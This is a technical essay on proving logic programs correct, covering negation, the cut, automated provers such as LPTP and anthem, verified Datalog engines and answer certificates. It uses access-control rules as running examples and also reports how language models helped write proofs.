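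A program is correct if everything that succeeds is in St and nothing in Snf fails. It is complete if everything in Snf succeeds and everything outside St fails. For the original blocked-list program, let both sets contain the two facts about users, blocked(ben) and enter(ana). If the entry for Ben is missing, the query blocked(ben) fails. Under the earlier definitions, this failure only made the program incomplete. Under the new ones, it is enough to make the program incorrect, even if no one asks whether Ben may enter.

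When a specification allows a predicate either to succeed or to fail, a predicate defined by its negation has the same leeway. Suppose Carl is under investigation and the policy permits either blocking him or letting him in. Then blocked(carl) is in St but not in Snf. Since blocked(carl) may fail, enter(carl) may succeed and has to be in St. Since blocked(carl) may also succeed, enter(carl) may fail and cannot be in Snf.

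In the unusual cases, some facts are in Snf but not in St, so they must neither succeed nor fail. The only correct behaviour is an endless search. Drabent uses this for drawn positions in the game.

### The extended tests

To prove a program correct under Kunen's semantics, we check two things. The first check extends Clark's test. For each rule instance, if all the conditions are allowed to hold, the head must be in St. A plain condition is allowed to hold if it is in St, and a negated one if the fact after "not" is outside Snf.

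The second extends the coverage test. Each fact in Snf must be the head of some rule instance whose conditions are guaranteed. A plain condition is guaranteed if it is in Snf, and a negated one if the fact after "not" is outside St.

In the blocked-list program, the entry rule passes the first test even when Ben is missing from the list. The rule's instance for Ben requires blocked(ben) to fail, which the specification forbids, so the test treats that condition as one that cannot hold. The second test fails because nothing covers blocked(ben), which shows that the wrong permission comes from the list rather than the rule.

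Drabent's smallest example defines odd numbers, with s(X) standing for the number after X:

```
o(s(X)) :- not o(X).
```

Snf contains o(t) for each odd number t. St contains these atoms and also o(t) for every term t that is not a number. The rule passes the first test because if a number is not odd, the next number is odd. The rule also covers each odd number n, because n - 1 is even and so o(n - 1) is not in St.

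Without negation, coverage was only needed for completeness. It is now part of the proof of correctness, and semi-completeness comes free. To see why, take a query without variables in a correct program, and suppose that the search stops normally. If the fact is in Snf, it cannot have failed, so it succeeded. If the fact is outside St, it cannot have succeeded, so it failed. (Queries with variables need a technical assumption about the supply of names.)

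Proofs for the well-founded model also need the decreasing numbers used in completeness proofs without negation. In the version that Gérard Ferrand and Pierre Deransart published in 1993, the numbers apply to the facts in Snf and only to plain conditions. Suppose the policy says that Carl and Dora must both be blocked, but nobody has entered a fact to that effect. The facts blocked(carl) and blocked(dora) then cover each other through the link. The decreasing numbers rule out this circle, but without them the program passes both tests. It is correct in ordinary Prolog, where the search for blocked(carl) never ends and Carl never gets in. In the well-founded model, however, blocked(carl) is false and Carl may enter. Moving the same rules to a Prolog system with tabling can therefore make a correct program incorrect.

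These tests do not prove answer set programs correct, because the specifications describe single facts, while such a program produces a collection of sets of facts. However, Drabent does get a limited guarantee from the first test. If a program passes it, any stable model that contains all of Snf lies within St. With a suitable choice of Snf and St, this shows that no stable model of the example blocks both of Eve's accounts.

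### Proving that the search stops

Drabent and Miłkowska divide the full correctness of a logic program into correctness, completeness and clean termination, which means that the search ends without run-time errors. Only clean termination depends on the engine's execution order.

Negation makes termination more important. A plain query can return a useful answer and then go on searching forever, but "not blocked(carl)" cannot succeed until the search for blocked(carl) has finished and failed. Drabent illustrates this with a graph with arrows from a to b and from b to a, and a separate node c. The usual two rules for finding paths derive every connection that exists, so without negation the program is complete. With negation, the query for a path from a to c must fail before its negation can succeed, but Prolog circles between a and b forever. The query from c to a fails at once because no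 arrow leaves c.

One remedy is tabling. The other is to add an argument to the path predicate that lists the nodes already visited, and to use negation to require that the next node is not on the list. Drabent proves this version correct and complete. The program terminates because the graph is finite and the list can grow only until it contains every node. The same change would make the search for Carl terminate.

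For programs without negation, the standard way to prove termination again uses numbers that decrease from the head of a rule to its conditions. The numbers of the query's instances must have an upper limit, or the countdown has no fixed starting point. Asking whether a is in a given list meets this requirement, but asking for all lists that contain a does not, and that search goes on forever. Prolog's left-to-right order allows a weaker condition. In the rule about linked accounts, Prolog evaluates blocked(Y) only after finding a link from X to Y, so the numbers only have to decrease along links that exist. If the links form no loops, each account's number can be based on the length of the longest chain of links starting from it.

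### Where Prolog departs from its logical reading

Four features of real Prolog can make its behaviour differ from the logical meaning of the rules. Negating an affected query reverses the error, so a query that wrongly succeeds makes the negated condition wrongly fail, and vice versa.

| Feature | Threatens without negation | Threatens inside a negated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order of rules | termination | termination |
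| Skipped occur-check | correctness | completeness as well |
| Cut | completeness | correctness as well |
| Unbound variables after "not" | does not arise | correctness and completeness |

Prolog tries rules in the order they appear, and if one of them starts an endless search, it never reaches the later ones. Suppose the programmer has placed the fact blocked(carl) below the rule about links. Prolog then loops between Carl and Dora and never reaches the fact. If the fact comes first, Prolog finds the block immediately. The order cannot produce a wrong answer, and it can make Prolog miss an answer only if an endless search comes first.

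The skipped occur-check affects even the list-joining program. Prolog answers yes to app([], X, [a|X]), as if some list stayed the same when a was put in front of it. The cause is the repeated variable in the fact app([], L, L). Skipping the check is safe for any rule whose head has no repeated variable, which includes the three rules about accounts. *Logic + control* uses this observation for every rule of the SAT solver except one, which needs a separate argument. Older theory required that no order of unification could trigger the check, but Drabent shows that one order that avoids it is enough. For instance, unifying p(a, f(X), X) with p(b, Y, Y) could trigger the check, but comparing a with b first makes unification fail before that happens.

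Unbound variables cause trouble when a programmer writes the entry rule the other way round:

```
enter(X) :- not blocked(X), user(X).
```

Prolog still answers yes to enter(ana). But when someone asks who may enter, X has no value yet, so Prolog checks whether anybody is blocked. It finds Ben, so the negated condition fails and Prolog reports that nobody may enter. *On Correctness of Normal Logic Programs* (Drabent, 2022) lists the cases that a sound system can decide. "Not A" succeeds if A fails, and it fails if A succeeds without restricting its variables. In all other cases the query flounders, meaning the system has to stop without an answer. Ordinary Prolog gives an answer even in those cases.

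The result can also be a wrong yes. Drabent's slides include a program that tests whether every element of one list occurs in another, by looking for a counterexample:

```
ss(L, M)  :- not nss(L, M).
nss(L, M) :- m(X, L), not m(X, M).
```

Here m is list membership. The program works because m(X, L) gives X a value before the negated condition uses it. If we swap the two conditions in the second rule and ask about the lists [b] and [a], Prolog finds that [a] has an element, so it finds no counterexample and wrongly answers that every element of [b] is in [a].

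### Completeness with the cut

Since a cut can only lose answers in a program without negation, some programmers use it freely where a single answer is enough. Consider a cut in the rule about links:

```
blocked(X) :- linked(X, Y), !, blocked(Y).
```

Suppose Fay, another user, has links to Ana and to Ben, in that order. Because of the cut, Prolog commits to the link to Ana and never tries the link to Ben. Ana is not blocked, so the query blocked(fay) fails, and the entry rule wrongly lets Fay in.

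Drabent (2016), in *Proving completeness of logic programs with the cut*, strengthens the coverage test to deal with this, for programs without other negation. A rule must cover each required fact as before, and no earlier rule for the same predicate may reach a cut on a relevant query, since that would keep Prolog from trying the covering rule. If the covering rule itself contains a cut, the rest of the rule must be able to produce the fact whichever answer Prolog finds first for the conditions before the cut. The rule about links fails this requirement because the first linked account may be the wrong one. The proof also needs a description of the queries that can arise during a run, and the search that remains after the cuts must be finite. If all these conditions hold, Prolog finds every required answer.

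The description of queries matters because a cut can be harmless for some queries and not for others. One of Drabent's example programs checks whether one list is included in another, and uses a cut to stop searching for an element once it has been found in the second list. When both lists are fully known, the cut loses no answers, and programmers call it a green cut. But when someone asks which one-element lists [X] are included in [1,2], Prolog finds X = 1 and misses X = 2.

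A red cut is one that a program needs to avoid wrong answers. Programmers often write negation itself this way:

```
enter(X) :- blocked(X), !, fail.
enter(X).
```

If X is blocked, Prolog commits to the first rule, which is written to fail. Otherwise, it tries the second rule and lets X in. Drabent proves that programs of this form succeed, as they should, whenever X has a definite value and the search for blocked(X) ends in failure. However, his theorem covers only completeness. Clark's test ignores the cut and rejects the program, because the second rule on its own admits everyone. If someone deletes the cut by mistake, the program lets Ben in.

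## Proofs about programs found and checked by machine

The proofs so far were short enough to write and check by hand. Proofs about larger programs are better left to an automated theorem prover, which takes axioms and a conjecture in first-order logic and searches for a proof. These provers do not handle Prolog or answer set programs directly, so a tool must first translate the program into axioms. LPTP does this for Prolog, and anthem does it for answer set programs.

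### Success, failure and termination as separate predicates

Robert Stärk wrote LPTP (Logic Program Theorem Prover) in the mid-1990s as a proof assistant for Prolog. It covers programs with negation but without the cut, and it assumes that the engine performs the occur-check. Mesnard and colleagues translated Stärk's axioms into a format that general provers can read. Their running example adds numbers written as 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on:

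```
nat(0).
nat(s(X)) :- nat(X).
add(0, Y, Y).
add(s(X), Y, s(Z)) :- add(X, Y, Z).
```

The translation replaces each predicate with three. The first, nat_succeeds(x), holds if a search that explores all branches side by side finds an answer to nat(x). The second, nat_fails(x), holds if Prolog stops without an answer, and the third, nat_terminates(x), if Prolog stops after finitely many answers. Two axioms connect them: no query both succeeds and fails, and every query that terminates does one or the other. The rules of the program supply the definitions, in the style of Clark's completion:

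```
nat_succeeds(x)    if and only if  x = 0, or x = s(y) for some y with nat_succeeds(y)
nat_fails(x)       if and only if  x ≠ 0, and nat_fails(y) for every y with x = s(y)
nat_terminates(x)  if and only if  nat_terminates(y) for every y with x = s(y)
```

The rule "p if not p" causes a contradiction in the ordinary completion, but separate predicates for success and failure avoid this. With them, the rule becomes "p succeeds if and only if p fails". Since p can't do both, it does neither, so it doesn't terminate, just as in Prolog. Stärk showed that his axioms are consistent for every program. They also reflect Prolog's left-to-right order. For "A, B" to terminate, A must terminate, and so must B unless A fails.

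### A proof by induction

Suppose we want to prove that add(x, 0, x) succeeds whenever x is a natural number. In the new vocabulary, nat_succeeds(x) should imply add_succeeds(x, 0, x) for every x.

The definitions are enough to prove this for any particular number, such as s(s(0)). Proving it for all numbers at once takes induction, and first-order logic needs a separate induction axiom for each property. The translation therefore generates one for the property in question. It takes the definition of nat_succeeds and inserts the property:

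```
If, for every x,
    [x = 0, or x = s(y) for some y with nat_succeeds(y) and add_succeeds(y, 0, y)]
    implies add_succeeds(x, 0, x),
then, for every x,
    nat_succeeds(x) implies add_succeeds(x, 0, x).
```

The premise is essentially Clark's test for the two rules of nat, which leaves the prover with two cases. If x is 0, the prover must show add(0, 0, 0), which is an instance of the fact for add. If x is s(y), the rule for add derives add(s(y), 0, s(y)) from add(y, 0, y).

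The complete file contains 15 axioms and the conjecture. Mesnard and colleagues gave it to E and Vampire, two powerful and freely available provers, which assume the conjecture is false and look for a contradiction. Both found one in a fraction of a second.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a user gets an answer, because Prolog's depth-first search might run forever on another branch. A second theorem rules this out by showing that add(x, y, z) terminates if x or z is a natural number. Vampire proves this theorem just as quickly, with the help of two lemmas.

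Lemmas matter even for such a small program. The claim that add(x, y, z) implies add(y, x, z) is false in general, since add(0, a, a) succeeds for any constant a but add(a, 0, a) fails. It is true if x and y are numbers, and Vampire proves that version in a fraction of a second when given two earlier results as lemmas, neither of which it generated itself. One is the theorem about add(x, 0, x). The other is that, for numbers x and y, add(s(x), y, z) implies add(x, s(y), z), which Vampire needed about a minute to prove.

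### How often the provers succeed

LPTP comes with a library of programs and of theorems that already have LPTP proofs. Mesnard and colleagues ran E and Vampire on eleven parts of it. They speak of about 400 properties, though the numbers they list for the eleven parts add up to 463. A selection of the results shows how many properties at least one of the provers could prove:

| Part of the library | Properties | Within 1 second | Within 60 seconds |
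|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | 91 | 88% | 97% |
| Lists | 84 | 94% | 99% |
| Sublists (suffix) | 31 | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 42 | 62% | 76% |
| Greatest common divisor | 11 | 45% | 45% |
| Ackermann function | 3 | 33% | 33% |

The provers' average success rate after 60 seconds is about 83% when each of the eleven parts has equal weight, regardless of size. They succeeded on about 91% of all the properties.

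The extra 59 seconds made no difference for the greatest common divisor and the Ackermann function, because the provers lacked the necessary axioms. The program for the greatest common divisor has two predicates that call each other, and the translation has no induction axioms for that case. Two of the three properties of the Ackermann function need an induction inside another induction, and the translation supplies only the outer one. LPTP can handle both kinds of induction, so these failures don't indicate a fault in the programs.

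The high rates elsewhere partly reflect Stärk's work. For each property, the provers could use all the earlier ones as axioms, and Stärk had divided the difficult proofs into small lemmas. Mesnard and colleagues say this probably helped. So the experiment measures how often a prover can take the next step in a proof that an expert has already planned. I expect lower rates for a program nobody has analysed.

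### Two kinds of equivalence

An answer set program can have several stable models, so anthem compares all of them with those of another program or with a list of logical formulas. *ANTHEM 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. This version accepts part of the input language of the solver clingo, including negation, arithmetic and simple choice rules, which let a model include or omit a fact. It does not accept aggregates, which count things or add them up. Anthem translates the rules into first-order formulas and passes the resulting problems to Vampire.

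Two programs are strongly equivalent if one can replace the other inside any larger program without changing its stable models. This is more than having the same stable models. Compare two one-line programs:

```
enter(ana).
enter(ana) :- not blocked(ana).
```

Each program has a single stable model, in which Ana may enter. If someone later adds the fact blocked(ana), Ana may still enter under the first program but not under the second. The programs are therefore not strongly equivalent, and replacing one with the other could change who may enter when facts are added later.

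To prove strong equivalence, anthem makes two copies of each predicate. Roughly, the "there" copy describes the facts used to decide negated conditions, and the "here" copy describes what the rules then derive. An extra axiom ensures that whatever holds here also holds there. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when their translated formulas are equivalent under these axioms. In the example, Ana may enter both here and there under the first program's formula, but under the second's only if she isn't blocked there. The formulas differ when she is blocked there, so no proof exists.

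Strong equivalence is often too strict a requirement. A programmer who speeds up a program usually changes its auxiliary predicates, which is acceptable as long as the output stays the same. External equivalence allows such changes. Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2023) define it in *External Behavior of a Logic Program and Verification of Refactoring* relative to a user guide, which lists the inputs, the assumptions about them and the predicates that count as output. Two programs are externally equivalent if they give the same output for every input that the user guide permits.

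### Two programs for prime numbers

The standard example finds the prime numbers from a to b:

```
composite(M*N) :- M = 2..b, N = 2..b.
prime(P) :- P = a..b, not composite(P).
```

The first rule multiplies all pairs of numbers from 2 to b, and the second keeps the numbers that aren't among the products. A faster version only tries first factors up to the square root of b:

```
sqrtb(R) :- R = 1..b, R*R <= b, (R+1)*(R+1) > b.
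composite(M*N) :- sqrtb(R), M = 2..R, N = 2..b.
prime(P) :- P = a..b, not composite(P).
```

The user guide says that a and b are integers, that a is greater than 1, and that only prime counts as output. For a = 10 and b = 15, both programs return 11 and 13. The first forms 196 products and the second only 28. Their stable models differ, since only the first contains composite(25), but the user guide makes this irrelevant. (Without the assumption about a, the programs would still agree with each other, but both could list 1 as a prime.)

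To prove the equivalence for all a and b, anthem forms the completion of each program and renames one of the two composite predicates to distinguish them. It takes as axioms the completed definitions of the auxiliary predicates and the assumptions from the user guide. Vampire then has to derive each program's definition of prime from the other's. This requires the elementary fact that if a product i·j is at most b, then i or j is at most the square root of b.

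Vampire did not find the proof within the five-minute limit that Fandinno and colleagues set in their 2025 experiments. They then supplied a proof outline. It defines sqrt(i, n) to mean that i² ≤ n < (i+1)², and continues with four lemmas:

1. If sqrt(i, n) holds and (i+1)² ≤ n+1, then sqrt(i+1, n+1) holds.
2. Every n ≥ 0 has some i with sqrt(i, n).
3. If b ≥ 1, the program's sqrtb agrees with this definition.
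4. If i and j are not negative, i·j ≤ b and sqrtb(m) holds, then i ≤ m or j ≤ m.

Anthem proves the second lemma by induction, so Vampire has to show that it holds for n = 0 and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n+1. Each lemma becomes an axiom only after Vampire has proved it. A false lemma therefore wastes time but can't lead to a false theorem. With the outline, the whole proof took about 29 seconds on eight processor cores.

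Anthem can also compare a program with a specification in first-order logic. In the specification for the first prime program, prime(x) holds if and only if x lies between a and b and has no divisor d with 1 < d < x. Vampire took under two seconds to prove, without help, that the program meets this specification.

Formulas can express requirements that Drabent's sets of facts cannot. One of anthem's examples is the exact cover problem, which involves selecting sets that together contain every element exactly once. The specification includes a formula requiring that no two selected sets overlap. The rule that nobody may both submit and approve a payment has the same form. If a user deletes one of the formulas for exact cover, the full check fails because the rest no longer describe the program's output completely. But the user can run the check in one direction only, and anthem then proves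 that the program satisfies the remaining formulas.

| Task | Without help | With a proof outline |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cover against its formulas | 0.10 s | not needed |
| First prime program against its formula | 1.77 s | not needed |
| First prime program against the faster one | over 5 minutes | 29.47 s |
| Division | over 5 minutes | 1.68 s |
| Frame problem, two versions | over 5 minutes | 7.88 s |

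These are times on eight cores. Ten of the 13 problems in the experiments needed no outline. All 13 come from anthem's collection of examples, so the results are little evidence of how anthem would handle an industrial program. The most realistic is the frame problem, which concerns what stays the same when an action changes part of the world. Its two programs describe this for any number of time steps, and a single inductive lemma was enough to prove them equivalent for every number of steps.

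Earlier versions needed more help and could be less safe to use. In *Verifying Tight Logic Programs with anthem and Vampire*, Fandinno, Lifschitz and colleagues (2020) verified a two-rule program for square roots with 13 lemmas and an induction axiom that they wrote by hand. The tool did not check that axiom, so a mistake in it might have let Vampire prove anything. Version 2.0 removes this risk by generating and checking both steps of an inductive lemma.

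### Programs that anthem rejects

Anthem's proofs of external equivalence depend on the completion, which can have models that are not stable. For example, the completion allows Carl and Dora to be blocked only because of each other. The completion's models are the same as the stable models if the program is tight, meaning that no predicate depends on itself through conditions without "not". Anthem rejects programs that are not tight.

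The tightness requirement is a serious restriction for access control. The rule about linked accounts isn't tight, and neither is the rule that lets a reader pass a document on, because it makes may_read depend on itself. Anthem can still test such programs for strong equivalence, which doesn't require tightness. A user can also turn off the tightness check after proving a weaker condition called local tightness, as Fandinno and colleagues did for the frame problem. But anthem has no procedure for checking local tightness, so the user's proof becomes part of the trusted base.

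A second restriction is that auxiliary predicates may not depend on one another circularly, with or without negation, and no choice rule may define them. This is because anthem treats their definitions as axioms, which only works if those definitions determine exactly which facts hold. Users cannot turn this check off.

Work on extending the language is under way. *SM-based Semantics for Answer Set Programs Containing Conditional Literals and Arithmetic* (2025) gives a translation for conditions that themselves contain an "if", and proves that it matches the behaviour of clingo. The translation is planned for the automated tool but has not yet been added. *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting* (2025) covers programs that count, which is a step towards handling aggregates.

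### What a timeout means

When Vampire runs out of time, anthem prints "Failure!". The manual from Potassco, the project behind clingo, notes that this doesn't prove the programs different. It means only that one prover, with certain axioms and settings, found no proof in the time allowed. The claim may be false, its proof may need axioms that the prover wasn't given, or the proof may be hard to find.

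The 2023 paper on external behaviour has an example of a false claim that two programs are equivalent. Both programs define orphans from data about parents and about who is alive. In the example data, Jacob and Rachel are the parents of Joseph, and all three are alive. One program lists Jacob and Rachel as orphans, since the data contain no living parents for them, and the other lists nobody. Because the outputs differ, no amount of computing time would produce a proof of equivalence without a further assumption. Anthem can prove the programs equivalent once the user guide includes the assumption that everyone has exactly one father and exactly one mother, which many people would take for granted but which the example data violate.

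Search can also fail for more mundane reasons, such as the form of the formulas. Anthem normally splits every "if and only if" into two implications. In an example from Potassco's manual, it fails to prove a simple pair of prime programs equivalent within 30 seconds when this feature is off, but succeeds when it is on.

Adding lemmas can stop a prover from finding a proof. In *Case study*, Mesnard, Payet and Vanhoof (2026) used LPTP to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, and also ran the provers E and Vampire on each lemma for 20 seconds. The provers proved the main theorem from the lemmas in the first round but not in the second, when more lemmas were available, probably because there were more combinations to search.

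After a timeout, a user can allow more time, look for a missing assumption or add a lemma. The user can also run both programs on small inputs, since a single difference in output disproves the equivalence. If none of this settles the claim, it remains unproved, and a team that only releases verified changes would have to hold back the change even though it may be correct. No prover can avoid this in every case, however fast the computer.

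### Language models as authors of proofs

Many failures come down to a missing lemma, which a language model can sometimes supply. In the study of the square root of 2, the researchers wrote the main proof and left its lemmas unproved. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, the LPTP manual and two libraries of existing proofs. Whenever LPTP rejected a proof, they passed the first incorrect step back to the model. It proved six lemmas directly and two after corrections, and added a useful lemma of its own. It could not prove that p is even whenever p² is even until the researchers suggested treating even and odd numbers separately.

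The provers E and Vampire proved 5 of the 10 statements in the first round and 9 of the 12 in the second, and they run free of charge on an ordinary computer. But their proofs are in a form that LPTP can't check, so those proofs can't go into its library, whereas the model's proofs can.

A follow-up task shows why Stärk's three predicates are useful. The researchers wrote a Prolog query that searches for whole numbers p and q with no common factor such that p² = 2q². They asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to prove that the query has no answer. The model first planned to prove that the query fails. The researchers explained that this could not work, because a query fails only if its search ends without an answer, and this search never ends. The model then proved that the query does not succeed.

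In a second *Case study*, Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a larger task, the first 33 exercises of a well-known Prolog collection. The model had to write each program and its tests, then prove properties such as termination and the uniqueness of the result. It produced about 150 lines of Prolog and 257 lemmas with some 11,800 lines of proof, almost 80 lines of proof for each line of program. LPTP accepted all the proofs. Each exercise took between 15 minutes and several hours.

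The model needed the most guidance in proving that the programs compute what they should. The researchers almost always gave it hints about what to prove, and sometimes the full statement in ordinary language. For a primality test, they asked for both soundness and completeness, and the model proved that is_prime(n) succeeds exactly when n is at least 2 and the query divides(d, n) fails for every d from 2 to n - 1. But the model also wrote the predicate divides, and if it had defined divides wrongly, these two theorems could still be true without being about prime numbers. A theorem about a later exercise, which splits a number into prime factors, provides an independent check because it establishes that the product of the factors is the original number.

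In a further experiment on eleven of the exercises, models could call LPTP directly and revise their proofs until it accepted them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested a wider variety of properties than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only Claude managed to prove them.

All these programs are short, and the researchers list scaling up as an open problem. Results for newer models come from outside logic programming. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asked models to prove that pairs of programs are equivalent, using 100 pairs per programming language, and had a separate checker verify every step. The study's framework raised the share of accepted proofs from 40.5% to 73.5% for GPT-6-Luna and from 53.0% to 79.5% for GLM-5.3. Some models were about equally good at judging whether two programs are equivalent but differed substantially in the proofs they could construct,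 so a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model can also prove it.

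## Verified engines and checked answers

To guard against faulty engines, developers can prove the engine's code correct once, for every program and database it accepts. Alternatively, they can leave the engine unproved and check a certificate for each answer, in which case only the checker needs to be proved correct.

### Faults that testing left behind

Zhang and colleagues tested four Datalog engines, including μZ, which is part of the SMT solver Z3. An older random-testing tool, queryFuzz, had already found eight logic bugs in Soufflé, and by Zhang's analysis all eight came from optimisations. In reply to a bug report, one developer wrote that "the worst thing a database can do is to give wrong outputs."

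Relational databases have many more users and similar faults. *GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) cites results from two testing tools. EET found 35 logic bugs in five database systems, including one that had been in PostgreSQL for 20 years. SQLancer++ reported 196 bugs in 18 systems, 140 of them logic bugs.

Compilers offer some evidence that proofs prevent such faults. Csmith generates random C programs to test compilers, and its makers reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no wrong output from the parts the proof covers. But such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years.

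### Datalog engines with a proof

Researchers built the first verified Datalog engine in Rocq in 2017. It computes the least model by forward chaining and handles negation as long as no predicate depends on its own negation. They proved that the engine always stops, that its output is a model and that no smaller model exists. For Datalog without negation, this means that the engine returns exactly M. Tantow and colleagues say that such prototypes cannot yet handle as much data as optimised engines.

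In *Certified Graph View Maintenance with Regular Datalog*, Bonifati, Dumbrava and Gallego Arias (2018) call the 2017 system a "toy engine". Their own engine, also verified in Rocq, accepts a smaller language in which every predicate has two arguments and the only recursion is following the same relation for one or more steps. This language is still sufficient to search for suspicious payments, where money can flow from one account to another and back through any number of intermediaries. When the data change, the engine updates its earlier results instead of starting again.

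The engine's soundness theorem does not exclude wrong answers. It shows that the graph after each update is a model of the program. A model contains everything that follows from its own facts, so the engine cannot leave out a consequence. But a graph with every possible connection is also a model, so an engine that added connections at random would satisfy the theorem too, provided it also added whatever follows from them. An access policy needs the opposite guarantee, that the engine adds only connections that follow from the program and the given facts.

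The proof also assumes that another algorithm correctly finds everything reachable in one or more steps, and that Rocq's translation of the engine into the language OCaml preserves its behaviour. The development is short, with 1,062 lines of definitions and 734 lines of proof. Bonifati and colleagues tested the engine on graphs with 1,000 nodes, where updating saved 13 to 16% of the time on dense graphs and 25 to 42% on sparser ones. They compared the engine only with itself, so these figures do not show how far it is behind production engines.

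One can also prove an optimisation correct and run the result on an unproved engine. Bégay, Crégut and Monin (2021), in *Developing and Certifying Datalog Optimizations in Coq/MathComp*, did this for a tool that checks which machines in a telecommunications network can reach each other. Their fast engine represents sets of numbers by bit patterns. A comparison between two variables can need exponentially many patterns in the number of bits, but a comparison with a constant needs only a few. They therefore replace a variable with constants. If an analysis of the program shows that X can only be 1, 2 or 3, the first rule below becomes the other three:

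```
s(X, Y) :- q(X), p(X, Y).

s(1, Y) :- q(1), p(1, Y).
s(2, Y) :- q(2), p(2, Y).
s(3, Y) :- q(3), p(3, Y).
```

An unnecessary value does no harm, because the engine still has to derive q(3) before it can use the last rule. Omitting a necessary value would lose answers, so a Rocq proof shows that the analysis never omits one. The proof removes a source of mistakes from when engineers rewrote such programs by hand, though the engine itself has not been verified.

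### Engines and proofs written by AI

Until recently, a verified engine was almost certain to be slow. Lao and Trummer had AI agents write database engines in the programming language Rust, with proofs for the verifier Verus. The agents first tried designs without proofs, then proved only the fastest one. Their general-purpose engine was 1.09 to 5.02 times as fast in total time as DuckDB and Umbra, two fast existing systems, and cost $2,833 to produce. Engines specialised for particular kinds of query were faster still.

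A fixed program generates the specification from the queries and the structure of the database. The agents can't edit the specification, because they might weaken it until the proof succeeded. The specification describes a set of permitted results, since SQL, the standard database language, often leaves the order of rows unspecified. In the same experiments, Umbra gave a wrong result, which later versions correct. An earlier system that only tested its AI-written code gave incorrect answers for 16 of 28 query templates.

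The trusted base still includes the formal description of SQL, the program that generates the specification, the verifier, the compiler and the runtime environment. The engine doesn't support recursive queries, so it can't yet replace a Datalog engine for a rule about chains of shares. But the experiment weakens the assumption that a full proof must take years of work and make an engine lose most of its speed.

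### Certificates for Datalog answers

Tantow and colleagues left their fast engine, Nemo, unproved. They convert its record of a derivation into a standard format, which a checker written and verified in Lean then reads. Their running example finds which points of a graph are connected:

```
edge(a, b).   edge(b, c).   edge(c, d).
trans(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
trans(X, Z) :- trans(X, Y), trans(Y, Z).
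```

The certificate for trans(a, c) can be a proof tree:

```
trans(a, c)
    trans(a, b)
        edge(a, b)
    trans(b, c)
        edge(b, c)
```

At the root, the checker looks for a rule with the same sequence of predicates, here trans, trans, trans. It matches the head first, so X is a and Z is c. Matching the first condition with trans(a, b) makes Y equal to b, so the second condition must be trans(b, c), which it is. If the tree had trans(c, c) there, Y would need two values and the checker would reject the step. It checks the other nodes the same way until it reaches the leaves.

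Trees repeat themselves when several conclusions share a step. A graph stores each fact once, and the most compact version is a numbered list in which each line refers to the lines it depends on. This one certifies both trans(a, c) and trans(a, d):

```
0  edge(a, b)
1  edge(b, c)
2  edge(c, d)
3  trans(a, b)   from 0
4  trans(b, c)   from 1
5  trans(c, d)   from 2
6  trans(a, c)   from 3, 4
7  trans(b, d)   from 4, 5
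8  trans(a, d)   from 3, 7
```

Each line may refer only to earlier ones. Without this condition, Carl's and Dora's linked accounts could each be blocked because the other is, even though every step would be an instance of a rule. If an engine supplies an unordered graph, the checker has to search it for such circles. It follows the references back from each fact and reports an error if it meets a fact already on its path.

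Tantow and colleagues proved in Lean that the checker accepts a tree exactly when the tree is valid, and a graph exactly when it has no cycles and every step is valid. Together with their theorem on proof trees, this means every accepted fact belongs to the least model. A rejected fact may still be true. When they added a superfluous reference from line 8 to line 6, the checker reported that no rule matched, although trans(a, d) remained true.

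The measurements below are from a mid-range laptop. They give the size of the certificates and the time to check them:

| Task | Nemo's reasoning | Trees | Ordered lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, chain of 1,000 edges | 59 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s |
| All 5,050 facts, chain of 100 edges | under 0.1 s | 53 MB, 2.7 s | 564 KB, 0.1 s |
| One fact, rules that use each result twice | under 0.1 s | 313 MB, 16 s | 12 KB, under 0.1 s |
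| 1,000 facts from a medical ontology | 7.8 s | 8.7 MB, 0.3 s | 4.4 MB, 0.2 s |

In the third task, the chain has only 20 edges, but each step uses the previous result twice, so the tree roughly doubles in size with every edge. The most realistic task classifies medical concepts. Its proofs are shallow, which Tantow and colleagues say is usual in real applications. Nemo's times don't include recording the derivations, so the total time for certificates is longer than the table shows.

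The prototype also can't check facts against the database, because its input files don't contain it. It accepts any fact without predecessors as a database fact. If the engine invented owner(carl), the prototype would accept the certificate for Carl's permission. In their slides, Tantow and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the engine to load the facts faithfully and not make any up. They recommend listing the assumed facts in production, so that a user could compare them with the database.

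### Showing that nothing is missing

A certificate covers only its own answer, so ruling out missing answers requires examining all the answers together. Tantow and colleagues include a second check for this, which takes a set of facts and tries every way of satisfying a rule's conditions with those facts. The check fails if any of them produces a head that is not in the set.

This check would catch CozoDB's error in the search for nodes from which one can take two steps. The graph's arrows satisfy the rule's conditions for node 0, but 0 is missing from the results. A set that passes the check is a model of the rules, so it contains every consequence of its own facts. If every fact in the set also has a valid certificate, the set contains exactly those consequences.

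Tantow and colleagues proved this check correct too, but they describe it as a first version without the optimisations that large models would need, and they report no running times for it. The check also can't detect when the engine has failed to load a database fact, since it only looks for consequences of the facts in the set.

Even a single "no" can require a long certificate. A model without may_read(carl, budget) proves that the rules don't let Carl read the budget, but every model contains all the consequences of the program. A certificate that lists the model's facts is therefore at least as long as the engine's complete output, which exceeds 1.8 million facts for the medical ontology. A short description of a model can replace the list, as S_corr does in Clark's test, but someone has to find that description.

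When a rule uses negation, a certificate for a positive answer takes more work because it must also show that something cannot be derived. A certificate for enter(ana), for instance, has to show that nothing blocks Ana. Verified engines already handle negation without loops, but in 2025 Tantow and colleagues knew of no certificate checker that did.

### Proof logs from solvers

When a SAT solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can print an assignment with one value for each variable. A checker only has to read through the formula once to confirm it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, all 2ⁿ assignments to its n variables fail, and the solver has to justify that some other way. It does so by proof logging, which means writing down the intermediate conclusions it reaches. Take four conditions on p and q:

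```
p or q
p or not q
not p or q
not p or not q
```

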